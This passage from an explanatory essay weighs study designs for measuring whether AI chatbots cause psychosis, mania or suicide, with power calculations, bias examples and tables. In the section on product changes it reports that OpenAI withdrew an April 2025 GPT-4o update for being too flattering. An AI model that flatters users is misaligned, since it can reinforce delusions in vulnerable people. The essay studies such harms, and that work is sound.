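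The German survey measured exposure well but had no question about whether a chatbot had made anyone worse. It included only five patients with a psychotic disorder, two of whom had consulted a chatbot. Its question covered only conversations about mental health, so someone who became deluded while discussing physics with ChatGPT could truthfully answer "no". This may exclude much of the relevant use, since only 18.4% of the Human Line Project reports analysed by Morrin and colleagues listed emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot.

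*The Parallel Consultation* found no validated screening questions about patients' AI use as of August 2026. The following month, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, proposed an interview guide with five topics: what AI the patient uses, why, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their grasp of reality or their safety, and how it affects daily life. They stress that AWARE is not a screening instrument and want clinicians to adjust the depth of questioning to the patient and the time available. Adjusting the depth makes sense for treatment but would bias a count, because clinicians would again ask most thoroughly when they already suspected a problem.

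*Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* suggests opening by telling patients that many people use chatbots and asking whether any have been "important to you". This wording might put patients at ease, but those who use ChatGPT only for recipes would probably answer "no", even though they belong in the denominator. Asking everyone two fixed questions, one about any use and one about hours per week, would produce a better count.

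In the invented example at the start, 500 of 1,000 harmed people sought care, and 54 were counted. If nine in ten of those 500 reported their chatbot use on a form, and the answer was recorded directly in a searchable field, reviewers would see 450 cases and count 405. The count would still miss the 500 people who never sought care. It would also rise more than sevenfold without any increase in harm, so a hospital that introduced the form could not compare its new figures with its old ones.

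### Following a group of users

In cohort event monitoring, researchers define a group of people, record their AI use, and log every health event over a fixed period. They don't have to decide whether a chatbot caused an event before recording it. If they contact everyone at regular intervals, they can also find events in people who never see a doctor, which hospital forms miss. Because they know how many people are in the group, they can calculate incidence.

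Rare harms require very large cohorts. If cases occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing at least one is

> P(at least one case) = 1 − e^(−rate × person-years)

For a 95% chance, the rate multiplied by the person-years has to equal about 3. At 1 case per 10,000 people a year, that takes about 30,000 person-years. But a study that sees a single case can say very little about the rate. To estimate it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, researchers need enough cases that

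> 1.96 ÷ √cases = 0.20

which gives 96 cases, or about 960,000 person-years. The required size depends heavily on what the researchers count:

| Event | Assumed cases per 100,000 a year | Person-years for a 95% chance of one case | Person-years to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis, no known risk factor (Alexander's strict estimate) | 1 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| AI psychosis (Alexander's overall estimate) | 10 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
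| First psychotic episode, any cause | 26.6 | 11,300 | 361,000 |
| Relapse in patients with schizophrenia | 30,000 (a guess) | 10 | 320 |

Relapses, shown in the last row, are so common that a study could measure their rate with a few hundred patients. To find out whether chatbots contribute, researchers would have to compare users with non-users. If 30% of non-users relapsed in a year and chatbots raised this to 36%, a study would need about 960 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several large clinics could recruit that many together. Detecting a doubled risk of first episodes would take about 92,000 person-years in each group.

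Such a comparison is unfair because users and non-users differ in other ways. The German patients who had consulted a chatbot were on average nine years younger than the others. Eating disorders at first seemed to be associated with chatbot use, with an odds ratio of 1.68, but the ratio fell to 0.99 after Diel and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. Most of the apparent link came from age. Loneliness and early symptoms could produce the same kind of error, and they are harder to measure and adjust for than age.

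Follow-up also has to be long enough. Among the 64 Human Line reports that gave a duration of chatbot use, the median was 12 months, and a quarter described 24 months or more. A four-week study would probably miss many such cases. But longer studies lose more participants, and someone who is becoming psychotic may be among the first to stop answering questionnaires. Linking participants to hospital records would identify those who were admitted.

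A survey that questions people only once cannot establish whether AI use or the harm came first. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. This may be because depressed people use AI more. The survey also measured the prevalence of depression, not its incidence.

### Comparing patients with other people

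In a case–control study, researchers recruit people who have recently become psychotic (the cases) and similar people who have not (the controls), and ask both groups the same questions about their earlier chatbot use. The groups therefore don't differ in whether AI use is brought up or whether the answer is recorded.

A study based on ordinary psychiatric notes would lack this protection. If 30% of cases and 30% of controls had used a chatbot heavily, but doctors discovered this in 80% of the heavy users among the cases and 40% among the controls, the study would find an odds ratio of 2.3 for a harmless product.

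A case-control study also needs far fewer participants than a cohort study. If 10% of controls were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, a study with about 280 cases and 280 controls would have an 80% chance of detecting the association. At the pooled international rate, Central Denmark would have about 370 first episodes of psychosis a year, so a study in a region of that size could recruit enough cases in about a year if three quarters of the patients took part.

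A case–control study does not measure incidence by itself, because the researchers choose how many cases and controls to recruit. Combined with a register that counts all the first episodes in the region, it can estimate how many of them the exposure caused:

> share of cases due to exposure = share of cases exposed × (odds ratio − 1) ÷ odds ratio

If 30% of the cases had been heavy users and the odds ratio were 1.5, the share of cases attributable to heavy use would be 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 10%. That would be 37 of the 370 first episodes, or about 2.6 per 100,000 residents a year. The formula assumes that the odds ratio reflects cause and effect.

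Patients and controls may not answer the same questions equally well. A patient's family may have spent weeks going over every conversation with a chatbot, while controls have no reason to remember their own. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking both groups to check the dates in their chat histories. Researchers should also ask about use before the first symptoms, since the illness itself may lead someone to use a chatbot.

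Buck and Maheux asked young Americans the same questions about chatbot use regardless of their risk of psychosis. But they measured that risk with a questionnaire, diagnosed no one, and asked about symptoms and chatbot use at the same time. Their survey is therefore a poor substitute for a case–control study of new illness.

### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who became ill and compares different periods in the same person's life. Suppose researchers find 100 people who went into hospital with mania during one year, each of whom had one four-week spell of heavy chatbot use. If 26 were admitted during their spell and 74 during the other 48 weeks,

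> rate ratio = (26 ÷ 4) ÷ (74 ÷ 48) = 4.2

Each person serves as their own control, so family history, sex and anything else that stays the same over the year cannot explain the result. Missing cases add little bias if hospitals are equally likely to record an admission during heavy use and at other times. Researchers would therefore have to select patients by admission for mania, because selecting those whose notes mentioned a chatbot would favour admissions during heavy use.

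Mania itself can produce the same result. Suppose chatbots are harmless, but 20 of the 100 patients began chatting through the night because they were becoming manic, and were admitted to hospital within four weeks. About six of the other 80 would by chance be admitted during a spell of heavy use. The total is again 26, and the rate ratio is 4.2.

López González reports that Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient who showers a lot when becoming manic. A self-controlled study of that patient would make showers look like a cause of mania. Researchers could leave out the weeks just before admission, but they would also discard any real harm that acted quickly. It would be better to date the first symptoms, if a relative or the chat log can establish when they appeared.

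Changes in use after the illness can also bias the ratio. If doctors tell patients to stay off ChatGPT, as they did with the British patient, there will be less heavy use after an admission than before it, and the ratio will tend to be too high. Suicide is especially hard to study with this design because there is no later period to compare.

Heavy use may also be too narrow an exposure to measure. Only 42 of the 185 Human Line reports mentioned intensive use, although others may have left it out because the project had no systematic reporting protocol. A comparison of heavy and light weeks would miss a harm that develops through modest daily use.

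### Linking chat logs to medical records

Chat logs could supply the dates that these designs need, because they record use whether or not a patient remembers it or a clinician asks about it. UCSF (2026) announced in January that it and Stanford planned to start a joint study later that year comparing patients' logs with their treatment records. No results had appeared by early December, and it is unclear whether the team has begun recruiting.

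The study seems to aim mainly at prediction. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that identify someone in an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict access or, for children, alert parents. The study could also help to show whether heavy use is a symptom of the illness, causes it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsens an illness that was coming anyway, which he calls a "chicken and egg" problem. But because it includes only people who are already patients, it cannot measure how often chatbot users become patients.

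Consent can also distort any rate calculated from donated logs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have been harmed, and 30% of the harmed patients agree to share their logs, compared with 60% of the others. The study would include 15 harmed patients and 570 others, for a rate of 2.6% instead of the true 5%. Patients who believe that doctors are spying on them are unlikely to hand over their conversations, and those in an acute episode may be unable to give valid consent until they recover. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has the opposite problem, because all 19 of its participants had reported harm. Patients may also delete their worst conversations or use a second chatbot they don't mention.

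*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes a larger system. Clinicians would send in brief reports of suspected episodes and invite patients to donate transcripts, which researchers would link to hospital admissions, changes in medication, self-harm and detention under mental health law. The proposal includes sensible privacy rules, such as storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research environments. Reports of suspected episodes would not provide a denominator, though the stated aim is to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". To get one, clinicians would have to invite every patient, or a random sample, before anyone suspected that a chatbot was involved.

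### Looking for a rise in the whole population

If chatbots made enough people ill, the total number of people with psychosis would rise even if nobody mentioned AI to a doctor. Population trends therefore don't depend on chatbot use being mentioned and recorded. But they combine the effect of chatbots with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

The yearly incidence of psychotic disorders in Ontario, Canada, rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023 but was stable or falling among those aged 21 to 50, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026). Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. If the rise was steady, it was about 1.8% a year, which would add 5.5% over three more years. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after ChatGPT could mistake that increase for an effect of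 chatbots.

Even without such a trend, random variation limits how small a rise a register can detect. The table gives the smallest rise in first episodes that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting if they compared a year without chatbots with a year in which people use them. It applies the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 to everyone.

| Population | First episodes expected in a year | Smallest detectable rise | Relative risk needed if 30% of people are users | Relative risk needed if only the heaviest 1% are affected |
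|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million (Central Denmark) | 372 | 23% | 1.8 | 24 |
| 15 million (roughly Ontario) | 3,990 | 6.5% | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 340 million (roughly the United States) | 90,440 | 1.3% | 1.04 | 2.3 |

A study in a province the size of Ontario could detect a modest risk spread across all users but would miss a sixfold risk confined to the heaviest 1% of users. A national American register could in theory detect smaller effects, but its 1.3% detection threshold is smaller than one year's change in incidence among young people in Ontario.

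Emergency department figures are available sooner but are less specific. New York City (2026) reported that the rate of mental health visits was stable from 2016 to 2023, when it was 982 per 100,000 adults. If AI psychosis sent 1 in 10,000 adults to an emergency department each year, the rate would rise only to 992. The figures also exclude patients who were then admitted to the hospital, and these would include many of the most severe cases of psychosis. The data end before GPT-4o came out.

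CDC's *Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* covers more recent months and provides monthly updates by age and sex. Its rates are apparently shares of all emergency visits, so a bad flu season could make mental health visits seem to fall.

Suicide is no easier to study this way. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, about as many as in the United States, a comparison of two years would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.8%, or about 900 deaths. Chatbots could contribute to several hundred deaths a year without producing a clear change in the total.

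*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* could compare American states because the 988 crisis line, introduced in July 2022, improved services more in some than in others. States that had previously left more calls unanswered improved the most, but the paper found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths. Researchers can't make the same comparison for ChatGPT, because it became available in every state on the same day. The crisis line also began only four months before ChatGPT, which complicates any study of suicides before and after the chatbot's release.

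### Using product changes as experiments

A change to a chatbot can provide a stronger test because the company chooses the date. If illness increased just after an update that made a chatbot more flattering, users who were becoming manic are unlikely to have caused the update. In an interrupted time series, researchers use data from the months before a change to predict what would have happened without it, then check whether the outcome jumped or its trend changed.

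*Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this method on a forum for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It measured the daily mood of the posts and the share devoted to each topic. These measures can show whether members were upset, but not whether anyone became ill. There seems to be no comparable study of diagnoses, admissions or suicides for GPT-4o's release in May 2024 or its April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew because it was too flattering.

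The April update would be hard to study because it was in use for only a few days. If it doubled the risk of a first episode of psychosis for four days among the 30% of people who used chatbots, Central Denmark would have about one extra case. Doctors often cannot date the start of a psychosis to within a week, so that case would be impossible to identify. OpenAI also introduced memory across chats that month, so any lasting rise after April could have come from either change.

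GPT-4o's release offers a longer period to study, but people took it up gradually while chatbot use was growing anyway. A company could run a much better experiment by giving an update to a random half of its users first and comparing hospital admissions between the two halves. Growing use and publicity should affect both halves equally. The company would need users' consent and access to their medical records, or a trusted third party to match users to their records.

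### Cost, speed and privacy

Voluntary reporting is quick and needs no cohort, so it will probably remain the first place where a new problem appears. The other designs take longer and ask more of patients, though the differences between them are large. These are rough judgements:

| Design | Cost | Time to a useful result | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Low | Weeks | Reports can identify patients |
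| Questions at intake | Low | Months | One more sensitive item in the record |
| Case–control study | Moderate | One to two years | Interviews about past use |
| Self-controlled case series | Low if dated use is available | Months | Needs dates of use, not full conversations |
| Cohort of patients with psychosis | Moderate | One to two years | Repeated questions and access to records |
| Cohort of the general population | Very high | Several years | The same, for far more people |
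| Linked chat logs | High | Years | Whole conversations, including details about other people |
| Population trends | Low | Months to years | Little risk, since the data are totals |

A natural first step is to ask about AI use at intake, and Bergson and colleagues also call for routine assessment. A clinic that asks every patient has most of what it needs to track later relapses among users and non-users. A cohort of a million ordinary users would make sense only if a company or a national health system could collect most of the data automatically.

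Privacy concerns need not rule out using chat logs. Many of these studies would need only a patient's weekly hours of use, which the patient could share without revealing any messages. Researchers would need the conversations only to examine how a delusion developed.

Some groups have begun planning larger studies. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a World Health Organization workshop in January that recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. In October, the new AI Psychological Research Coalition agreed on a plan that includes shared research infrastructure. Several of the coalition's backers campaign against technology companies, so it would help if its researchers published their case definitions and analysis plans before collecting data.
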